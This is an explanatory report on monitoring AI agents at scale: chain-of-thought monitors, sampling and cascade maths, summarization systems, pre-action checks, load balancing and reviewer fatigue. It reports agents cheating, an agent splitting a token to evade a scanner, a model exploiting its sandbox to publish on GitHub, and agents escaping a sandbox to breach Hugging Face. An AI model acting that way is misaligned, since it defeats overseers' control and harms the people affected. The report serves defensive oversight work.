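The agent's written reasoning makes up much of a full record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well monitors could predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated, in 24 environments. In almost all of them, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only the actions and answers. Monitors also benefited more from extra thinking time when they could see the reasoning.

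That result conflicts with the evidence that an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it apparently did with Mythos 5. One possible explanation is that the reasoning helps the monitor when the agent openly works out how to cheat, but misleads it when the agent has convinced itself of a plausible excuse. An operator with the budget for two readings could run one with the reasoning and one without.

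The advantage may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities would make the written reasoning less informative. Several ordinary steps in building better models improved one ability or the other, and the researchers expect monitoring through reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent. They call the two measures imperfect proxies.

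If a session looks doubtful, the operator can get more reasoning to read by asking the model a follow-up question. This takes little extra computation, and only in the sessions where the operator chooses to ask. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers waited until the model had finished, asked it a question such as whether it had done "something sketchy", and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning. Detection improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's answer, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

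### What employees' reports prove about recall

OpenAI supports its claims for the March monitor by noting that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is some evidence of good recall, but weaker than it seems.

Ecologists use the same kind of comparison to count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the monitor finds *M* cases, employees find *E*, and *m* cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

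$$N \approx \frac{M \times E}{m}$$

When the monitor has flagged everything that employees reported, *m* equals *E*, so the estimated total equals *M* and the monitor appears to have missed nothing. The estimate assumes that employees and the monitor detect misconduct independently, which is almost certainly false here. Employees report what they notice, and a monitor will usually flag agent misconduct that a busy programmer would notice.

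Suppose 60 of 100 harmful sessions are conspicuous and 40 are subtle. The monitor catches all 60 conspicuous sessions and 10 of the subtle ones. Employees report 12 of the conspicuous sessions. The monitor flagged all 12, but its recall across the 100 harmful sessions is 70%.

The number of reports also matters. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor had flagged all ten, its true recall on cases of that kind could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it had flagged all of a hundred reported cases, the lower limit would be 97%. Either result would rule out a monitor that regularly misses obvious misconduct, but neither would show how well it catches misconduct that no employee noticed.

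OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test, in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI noted that this test was in several respects easier than real use.

### The mathematics of sampling

Sampling takes less work than reading everything because the monitor leaves most sessions unread. How much the unread sessions matter depends on how often the same actor (a user, account or agent) does something harmful.

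Suppose that an actor commits *n* harmful acts. The operator reads each act with probability *s*, the sampling rate, and the monitor recognises a harmful act that it reads with probability *r*, its recall. A single act escapes with probability 1 − *sr*. If the acts are independent, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *sr*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the actor at least once is

$$1 - (1 - sr)^n$$

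With a sampling rate of 1% and perfect recall, the operator has a 1% chance of catching someone who acts once and a 63% chance of catching someone who acts 100 times. The table gives the chances at other sampling rates, also with perfect recall.

| Sampling rate | 1 harmful act | 10 harmful acts | 100 harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

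The running example has 100 harmful sessions a day. If one account is behind all of them, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of catching it on the first day and a 95% chance of catching it within three days. If each session instead comes from a different person who never returns, the sample catches about one of them a day, and waiting longer doesn't help catch the other 99.

Sampling therefore suits spam, fraud and other harms that benefit the attacker only when repeated. It fails for a single severe act, such as releasing a piece of malware or deleting a company's backups, because catching one 90% of the time requires reading at least 90% of the traffic. Even a repeat offender does some damage before being caught. The average number of acts up to and including the first one caught is 1/(*sr*), which is 100 at a sampling rate of 1%.

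The formula also slightly overestimates the chance of catching someone, because it assumes that the monitor has the same independent chance of detecting each act. Recall of 90% may instead mean that the monitor always detects nine methods out of ten and never the tenth. Someone who uses the tenth method 1,000 times will then go uncaught at any sampling rate. The operator must also be able to link acts to the same person. Someone who opens a new account for each of 100 acts looks to the operator like 100 people who each acted once. The operator can also review an offender's earlier sessions only if it has stored them.

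Random samples are better for measuring how common a problem is. Zhang found a rate of 2% for two kinds of misconduct among real coding agents. If 2% of sessions contain misconduct, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between about 1% and 3%. For harm at the running example's base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 will almost always contain no cases.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

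An operator can sample some kinds of session at a higher rate than others. Suppose that 200,000 of the 10 million daily sessions can make payments or change live systems, and that these include 80 of the 100 harmful sessions. The strong monitor can read 100,000 sessions a day. If the operator spreads those readings evenly, they cover 1% of all sessions, including about one harmful session. If the operator instead uses 90,000 of them on the risky group, they cover 45% of that group, including about 36 harmful sessions. The other 10,000 readings cover about 0.1% of the remaining traffic and will rarely include a harmful session.

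The next table compares this with the alternatives. The strong monitor is the cascade's second tier, with the same price and error rates as before.

| | Sessions the strong monitor reads | Computing cost per day | Harmful sessions caught | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | $100,000 | 95 | about 1,040 |
| Random 1% | 100,000 | $1,000 | 1 | 10–11 |
| Risk-weighted 1% | 100,000 | $1,000 | 34 | 11 |
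| Cascade | 100,089 | $2,000 | 85.5 | 11–12 |

A cascade is a form of risk-weighted sampling in which a cheap monitor estimates the risk of each session separately. The strong monitor reads every session the cheap one flags and none of the others, so the operator never learns what the cheap monitor missed.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's current layers of monitoring: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and then people. According to NDTV Profit, the reviewing model also checks a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, and the reviewing model checks all of this activity.

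In the running example, reading a 5% sample of unflagged sessions would be poor value as a way of catching harm. It would add 495,000 readings a day, at a cost of $4,950, and the sample would include one missed harmful session every two days on average. It would also produce about 4,950 false flags a day, which would require 52 more reviewers unless the operator used a stricter threshold.

Sampling is much better as a way of measuring recall. Over 30 days the first tier catches 2,700 harmful sessions and misses 300. The sample includes about 15 of the missed sessions, and the strong monitor recognises about 14 of them. Dividing 14 by the 5% sampling rate and by the strong monitor's 95% recall gives an estimate of 295 misses, which puts the first tier's recall at about 90%. With only 14 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%, but even this rough estimate could not be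 made from a count of flags alone. The estimate still leaves out harm that neither monitor can recognise.

Risk weighting fails when the operator misjudges the risk. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors did not run on those evaluations, so their recall there was zero. Randomly sampling a small share of all activity, including work that seems safe, takes few resources and helps guard against this kind of mistake, though a capable agent that knew the sampling rates could still act where they were lowest.

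### Hierarchical summarization

A monitor that read sessions one at a time would miss some harm, even if it read every session in full. A single request to click a button on a website contains no evidence of fraud, and may come from someone testing a page. But a user who makes thousands of such requests may be running a click farm, which produces fake clicks on advertisements so that the advertiser pays for them.

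*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's answer to this problem. The company had recently given Claude the ability to operate a computer and expected misuse that it couldn't list in advance.

The method has two rounds of summaries. In the first, a language model reduces one interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. It records what the user seemed to want, any effects in the real world, and details such as the languages used. In the second round, a model receives hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user has been doing, discusses possible harms, and cites the interactions that best illustrate them. A click farm becomes visible in this round because the model receives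 the repetitive interactions together.

The model also assigns the user's activity to a harm tier, using written definitions with examples, and the tier determines which summaries go to a person. That reviewer reads the summary and then uses its citations to check the original interactions. Anthropic also tells the model to flag harm that the definitions don't mention. For instance, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed as a harm.

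A model must read an interaction in full to summarise it, so summaries save work only in later steps. If each interaction of 200,000 tokens has a summary of 300, a model can compare 300 interactions by reading 90,000 tokens instead of 60 million.

Every later round of review depends on what the first round kept. Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of interactions with the originals, from both internal tests and real use, and graded them on a four-point scale. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred and 98% complete enough. In a fleet producing 10 million sessions a day, the remaining 2% would be 200,000 incomplete summaries. This hardly matters for detecting a click farm, because the pattern is still visible when two interactions in 100 are lost, but a summary of a long session may omit a single harmful command that is the only evidence of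 harm. Summaries can therefore miss rare, severe acts, as random samples do, though much less often.

The usage summaries were harder to validate because they contain broader inferences about what a user is doing. Reviewers read the summary first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random selection of others. Sumers and colleagues report that the summaries proved highly reliable. But this procedure mainly tests summaries that already looked suspicious, because reviewers had no reason to open the underlying interactions when a summary made a harmful user look harmless.

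Longer and stranger material may also be harder to summarise than the computer use of 2024. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators used AI to help analyse what the agents had done. One investigator, Greenblatt, found that the analysis was often wrong or missing key details, according to Fortune (2026). An operator should therefore keep the originals and have someone check a random sample of summaries against them, including summaries that report no problems.

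### Clio and patterns across many users

Hierarchical summarization usually groups interactions by user, but an older Anthropic system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), groups them by subject. A model first extracts facts from each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software converts these facts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar lists into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a short description, and the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

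Clio and usage summaries catch different kinds of misuse. If a fraudster spreads work over 100 accounts, each account's usage summary may look innocent, but Clio can group the similar requests in one cluster. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. If a single user pursues one fraud through many different tasks, Clio may scatter the requests across clusters, but the fraud would show up in that user's usage summary.

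Clio processed 100,000 conversations for $48.81. At that rate, 10 million would cost about $4,900, although agents' sessions would cost more because they are longer than chats. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its other monitors. A model rated how concerning each conversation was from one to five, and analysts compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit material. An operator who relied only on individual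 flags might have taken these for isolated errors.

According to the paper, Clio isn't suited to rare events, including a single case of extreme misuse, and finding no suspicious cluster doesn't prove there is nothing to find. The ordinary version also discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives the example of discarding clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. If ten kinds of harm appeared in ten sessions each, that cut-off would remove them all. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches this protection off, lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts, and takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

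### Checking before the act or after it

Clio, usage summaries and OpenAI's March monitor all examine activity after it has happened. Checking actions before they are carried out can prevent harm, but it delays every action checked.

Codex has a setting of this kind called auto-review. When the agent attempts a tool call that needs elevated permissions, another model examines the call first and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that, in preliminary experiments on records from the attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. OpenAI had not applied auto-review to the evaluations where the attack began.

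The delay may be small. If each check takes two seconds, a session with 50 checked actions takes 100 seconds longer. False alarms are probably a bigger problem. Anthropic's two-stage monitor for Claude Code blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate about 18% of harmless sessions with 50 checked actions would have at least one false block.

A monitor that checks one action in advance also has no information about what will follow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a scanner blocked an agent's command because it contained an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The agent split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the complete token. The block had given the agent a hint about what the scanner detects, which a check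 afterwards would not have done.

OpenAI's remedy was a monitor that follows the whole session as it runs. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. When OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out.

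Checking afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, and it lets the monitor see how the session ended, but some acts can't be undone. The same publication describes a model that had improved a training method and was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but outsiders had already read it, and several used the method in their own work. The damage was slight, but if the model had leaked a password or a client's medical records, quick detection would not have undone the leak.

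An operator can compare the costs roughly. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *r* the monitor's recall, *H* the damage that would be done before a later check could stop it, and *c* the full cost of checking one action in advance, including waiting time and false blocks. Checking first is worthwhile when

$$r\,p\,H > c$$

If one action in 100,000 is harmful, recall is 90% and a check costs half a cent, *H* must exceed about $560. Deleting a client's database easily exceeds that threshold, while a clumsy edit to a file the user can restore doesn't. This favours advance checks for the few actions that are hard to reverse and later checks for everything else.

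Even when review is delayed, it should start before a long session ends. If an agent works for eight hours and the monitor reads the record half an hour after it stops, a harmful act in the first few minutes goes unexamined for almost eight and a half hours. OpenAI now has its reviewing model check frontier training runs and Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

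That would probably have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today, when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay somewhat overstates the system's performance, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall on this kind of behaviour. The alert would also have come too late to stop an agent that did its damage in the first five minutes.

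An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool warned OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and that the company failed to act on that and other signs. An internal team had noticed agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet as early as late May.

OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the teams on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building an automatic shutdown for evaluations, to be used if nobody responds. Until that works, up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause, and an agent working at the average pace of Anthropic's would make about 45 more decisions in that time.

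## How should monitoring work be shared among machines and people?

A harmful session waits first for a machine to check it and then, if the machine flags it, for a person to review it. Both waits delay any response. *Load balancing* means distributing this work so that no machine or person is overloaded while another is idle. The length of the wait depends mainly on *utilisation*, the arriving work divided by the capacity to handle it. The queue grows whenever utilisation is above 100%. Queues also form well below 100%, because sessions arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others.

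### Choosing a machine for each session

In the running example, 116 sessions need checking each second and each check takes an average of two seconds, so the operator needs at least 232 machines. Suppose it runs 250, which puts utilisation at 93%, and uses a program called a load balancer to assign sessions to them.

The simplest rule is to assign each session to a random machine. *Round robin* assigns sessions in turn, so every machine gets the same number. However, a machine that gets several long sessions falls behind and still receives its next one on schedule. The *least loaded* rule avoids this by sending each session to the machine with the shortest queue, which requires the balancer to track the length of all 250 queues. A single balancer can do this, but several balancers using counts a few seconds old may all pick the same apparently empty machine and overload it.

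A fourth rule is to pick two machines at random and send the session to the one with the shorter queue. The balancer has to look up only two queue lengths.

| Rule | Average time from arrival to finished check |
|---|---|
| Random machine | 27 seconds |
| Round robin | 14 seconds |
| Emptier of two random machines | 6 seconds |
| Least loaded, with exact counts | just over 2 seconds |

These figures assume that sessions arrive at random and that checking times vary widely around the two-second average.

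A well-known mathematical result supports the two-choice rule. If a balancer places *n* jobs on *n* machines at random, the busiest machine ends up with about ln *n* / ln ln *n* jobs. Azar, Broder, Karlin and Upfal showed that choosing the emptier of two random machines for each job reduces this to about ln ln *n*, as *Generalized Balls into Bins* (2026) recounts. These expressions describe how the load grows and leave out constants. With 10 million jobs on 10 million machines, the busiest machine would typically have about ten jobs under random placement and four under the two-choice rule.

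The second choice helps so much because a job lengthens a long queue only if both machines already have long queues. Suppose a quarter of the machines hold at least two jobs. Random placement gives one of them another job a quarter of the time, but the two-choice rule does so only one time in 16, which is a quarter squared. Machines with three jobs are therefore rarer, and the same squaring makes machines with four jobs rarer still.

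More choices add little. *What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) gives the largest load with *d* choices, for *d* of two or more, as

$$\frac{\ln \ln n}{\ln d} + \text{a constant}$$

so a third choice only divides the first term by about 1.6. The result also holds when jobs keep arriving and leaving, as they do in monitoring. *On the power of two choices* shows that the largest load then usually stays within a constant of the same value, even over long periods.

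Michael Mitzenmacher, a computer scientist, was among those who extended the idea to queues. For a very large number of machines at utilisation ρ, the average time from arrival to finish, measured in average checking times, is

$$T_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{two choices}} = 1 + \rho^2 + \rho^6 + \rho^{14} + \dots$$

At 93% utilisation these come to 13.5 and 2.9 checking times, which give the 27 and 6 seconds in the table.

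### Keeping one agent's history with one monitor

The calculation so far treats each session as a single job, but a monitor may check a long session many times as it runs. It is usually better to send all those checks to the same machine, which is called *session affinity*.

Sending all the checks on an agent's session to the same machine saves a lot of computation. Suppose a session has 50 turns of 4,000 tokens each. A language model that keeps its earlier work in memory reads each turn once, for a total of 200,000 tokens. If every check goes to a different machine, each machine has to read the whole history up to that point, and the total is 5.1 million tokens, about 25 times as many. An operator could avoid this by showing each machine only the latest turn, but the monitor would then miss any harm that an agent spreads over several steps.

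But affinity limits the balancer's ability to move work. If several busy agents share a machine, it falls behind while other machines are idle. A reasonable compromise is to use the two-choice rule when a session starts and then keep the session on the same machine. The operator should also store the history where other machines can reach it, so that one of them can take over if the first fails.

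Affinity doesn't help with harm that only shows across several agents, which still needs a separate monitor that compares sessions.

### What to do when the machines can't keep up

Suppose 50 of the 250 machines fail. The remaining 200 can check 100 sessions a second, but 116 are still arriving. The operator can let the excess sessions through unchecked, hold them until a machine is free, or check every session less thoroughly.

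If the system lets the excess through, 13.6% of sessions go unchecked, or about 57,000 in an hour. At the running example's base rate, the monitor catches about 0.5 fewer harmful sessions in that hour than it normally would. Nobody has to wait, but an unchecked action may be irreversible.

If the system queues the excess sessions, it eventually checks them all. After an hour, a new session waits more than nine minutes for its check, and the wait keeps growing until someone repairs the machines. An agent that needs approval before it acts has to stop work while it waits.

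Checking less deeply is often the best of the three options. If each check takes 1.7 seconds instead of two, perhaps because the monitor reads less of the record, 200 machines can check every session. The monitor then misses more of the harmful sessions it checks, but it still catches more overall than if it skipped 13.6% of sessions, as long as its recall stays above about 78% (90% × 0.864).

The right policy probably differs by action. Holding a bank payment for ten minutes does little damage, while holding every file search would make agents useless. An operator could hold irreversible actions, check the rest less deeply, and let actions through unchecked only if it can undo them later. The operator should set this policy in advance, because an attacker can deliberately overload a monitor.

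Retries can turn a small overload into a large one. If the 16 sessions a second that go unchecked are sent again a second later, along with 116 new ones, the machines receive 132 requests, then 148, and so on. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that unrestricted retries add load when capacity has fallen. She recommends limiting how much work the system admits, spreading retries out with random delays, and reserving some capacity for recovery.

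### How long a flag waits for a person

In the running example, 1,086 flags a day, or about 45 an hour, reach people after two tiers of monitors. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag handles 12 an hour. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses the same rate for analysts who review security alerts. The paper finds that each shift would need more than 37,000 analysts, based on network traffic from 2011 and perhaps optimistic false-alarm rates.

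Dividing 45.25 flags an hour by 12 gives 3.77, so the operator needs at least four reviewers on duty at all hours, which takes 12 eight-hour shifts a day. To find the wait, let λ be the number of flags arriving per hour, μ the number one reviewer handles per hour, *c* the number of reviewers, and *a* = λ/μ. If flags arrive at random and review times vary widely around five minutes (technically, if they follow an exponential distribution), the chance that a new flag has to wait is

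$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the average wait over all flags is *C*/(*c*μ − λ). Engineers call this the Erlang C formula, after the Danish mathematician who worked it out for telephone exchanges.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Average wait | Flags that wait more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
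| 3 | 126% | grows without limit | eventually all |
| 4 | 94% | 19 minutes | 22% |
| 5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 0.03% |
| 6 | 63% | 30 seconds | almost none |

Four reviewers have just enough capacity, but slow hours don't make up for busy ones because nobody can review flags before they arrive. Adding a fifth reviewer cuts the average wait to a tenth and costs about $1,150 a day, at the earlier price of four dollars for five minutes of work.

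In practice, more flags arrive at some hours than at others. Suppose two-thirds of them come during eight working hours, which is about 90 an hour. Four reviewers can handle 48 an hour, so 340 flags are waiting at the end of the day, and the night shift needs more than 13 hours to clear them. The operator should therefore schedule more reviewers for busy hours. Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait with four reviewers would fall by roughly half, whereas a few cases that take an hour each would lengthen it.

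An operator can also shorten the queue by flagging fewer sessions. With four reviewers, 10% fewer flags would cut the average wait from 19 minutes to less than six. This suggests raising the flagging threshold when the queue is long. If the system drops the least suspicious flags, it should lose fewer than 10% of the harmful sessions.

Social media platforms face the same decision. They typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to remove and which to send to a person, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Earlier mathematical models assumed that the person answers immediately. Lykouris and Weng add a queue, which delays the answer. Because the software learns from people's decisions, a long queue also slows its improvement.

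### Reviewing urgent flags first

A *priority queue* lets urgent flags go ahead of the others. The second monitor could label a flag urgent if, for example, an agent is deleting data or changing its own permissions. With four reviewers, the average wait until somebody is free, *W*₀, is 1.1 minutes for a flag at the front of the queue. If urgent flags take up a share ρ_u of the reviewers' capacity and all flags together take up ρ, the average waits are

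$$W_{\text{urgent}} = \frac{W_0}{1-\rho_u} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{other}} = \frac{W_0}{(1-\rho_u)(1-\rho)}$$

If 10% of flags are urgent, the urgent ones wait about 1.2 minutes and the others wait 21 minutes instead of 19. Urgent cases get a faster response than a fifth reviewer would provide, at no extra cost. The advantage shrinks if the monitor labels too many flags urgent. If it labels half of them urgent, those still wait only two minutes, but the rest wait 36.

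The second monitor will sometimes label a dangerous session as routine, which then waits longer than it would have in an ordinary queue. In a long overload, reviewers might never reach the routine flags. Operators can prevent this by raising a flag's priority as it waits.

### One queue or several

Flags wait less time when the four reviewers share one queue and whoever finishes first takes the next flag. The average wait is 19 minutes with a shared queue, compared with 50 minutes if the system deals flags out to the reviewers in turn and 82 if it assigns them at random. Separate queues are slower because one reviewer may have nothing to do while six flags wait for a colleague.

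Splitting the reviewers into two teams of two, such as one for cybersecurity and one for everything else, has a similar but smaller effect and gives an average wait of 40 minutes. This assumes each team gets half the flags. If 60% of the flags concern cybersecurity, that team gets 27 an hour and can handle only 24, so its queue grows without limit while the other team is busy only 75% of the time.

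Specialisation can still be worthwhile. If specialists need 4.5 minutes for a case instead of five, the average wait with two teams is about 12 minutes, which is shorter than with the shared queue. When reviewers are close to fully utilised, a small gain in speed shortens the wait a lot. Accuracy may matter more. If specialists recognise 95% of the harmful sessions they read and generalists recognise 80%, specialists will catch about 13 more a day. A good compromise is to send each flag to a specialist first and let anyone take it after it has waited, say, 15 minutes.

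### Reviewers get worse as they work

The queueing formulas treat a reviewer's hundredth case like the first, which is accurate for a machine but not for a person, who gets tired. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can properly review. Reviewers start to trust the software's output, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Queue statistics don't show this, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a very short queue. The problem can therefore exist long before a failure reveals it.

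In responses to a United States government consultation, two companies that build agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, named approval fatigue as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

Some of the best measurements of how human reviewers' performance changes as they work come from radiology, where people also look for rare problems in a long series of mostly normal cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang,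 Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. It also mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical.

A reviewer in the running example reads 96 cases in a shift, close to the 100 readings in the older study. If reviewers' recall fell steadily from 78% to 66% over a shift, they would recognise about 62 of the 85.5 harmful sessions they receive each day, compared with 67 if they stayed fresh. Fatigue would therefore make them miss about 5 more sessions a day, on top of the roughly 19 they would miss even if fresh. Reading mammograms is quite different from reading an agent's transcript, so these numbers may not apply to transcript review.

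Evidence from security alerts is thinner because few experiments have measured analysts' performance directly. Security professionals are hard to recruit, and their work is sensitive. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion-detection systems, which watch networks for attacks, are false. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. Reviewers in the running example would be in a similar position, since about 92% of the flags that reach them are false.

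Anthropic's test of Claude Code is closer to agent monitoring. In that test, paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The automatic monitor's rate stayed flat over the same sessions, according to Hyrax, a developer blog. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read a plan properly because it is a single substantial decision, or they may find more to disagree with in a plan. If the first explanation is right, an operator would do better to ask for one approval of a plan than for 50 approvals of its steps.

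### A simulated reviewer who tires

If reviewers get tired as they work, sending them more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) tested this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a simulation study published in June. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

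The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, the capacity *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every further case until it reaches 20%. For the reviewer's ℓ-th case, the chance of a correct decision is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th case, but is right only half the time by the 50th and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

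| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At low escalation rates, the software lets dangerous actions run without human review. At high rates, the reviewer has used up most of their attention on other cases by the time many of the dangerous actions arrive. The best rate is in between, and it is higher for a reviewer with more capacity.

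Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it. He says that the result follows from this assumption and that a study with real people would be needed to confirm it. The simulated reviewer never takes a break or recovers. Two-thirds of the test actions are dangerous, whereas in the running example only about one flag in 13 is. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe.

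The shape of the curve affects how much an operator gains by hiring more reviewers. With a capacity of 25, reviewers in the running example who read 96 cases a shift would catch only 49 of the 85.5 harmful sessions that reach them. If the operator hired twice as many reviewers and gave each 48 cases, they would catch 76. With the gentler decline from the mammography study, halving each reviewer's cases would catch only about two or three more harmful sessions. An operator therefore can't tell whether doubling its staff is worthwhile until it has measured how quickly its own reviewers tire.

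### Matching cases to people

Turan built on earlier research into *learning to defer*, in which software learns which decisions to make and which to pass to a person. Most of that research assumed a single expert who was always available and performed equally well all day.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) drops the first assumption. Its system, DeCCaF, assigns fraud alerts to a team of analysts who differ in skill and can each handle only so many cases. One model estimates how likely a bank account application is to be fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly, and it can learn this from past cases that were each reviewed by only one analyst. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding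 any analyst's limit.

Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best analyst for one case may be needed more for another. Suppose Anna has a 95% chance of judging the first case correctly and a 90% chance for the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for one case. If the system gives the first case to the better analyst, Anna gets it and Ben gets the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them raises the expected number to 1.8.

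Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios, which differed in the number of alerts and in how heavily misses counted relative to false alarms. DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of these errors by 8.4% on average. In five scenarios it was clearly better than an older method that gives each case to the best analyst who still has room, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment. The older method's average weighted total was slightly higher than that of random assignment in two scenarios.

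The paper also warns that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate rises and may look worse than those of less skilled colleagues. It suggests occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies fresh training data.

Unlike DeCCaF, FALCON, the system that Zhang and colleagues developed, models how reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer's performance improves during a warm-up period, then declines along an S-shaped curve as workload accumulates. Only cases sent to the reviewer add to that workload. FALCON learns by trial and error when to send a case to the reviewer, up to a fixed number of cases, so it can keep the reviewer fresh for a hard case later on.

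In image-classification tests, FALCON's average accuracy across different budgets was about one to three percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The advantage depended on how fast the simulated person tired. With a separate version of FALCON trained for each pattern of fatigue, the advantage was 0.8 points when the person hardly tired and 5 points when the person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. FALCON also did better when the simulated person's accuracy declined as it did in the mammography study. But no real person took part in the tests, and the model assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers before the end of a session.

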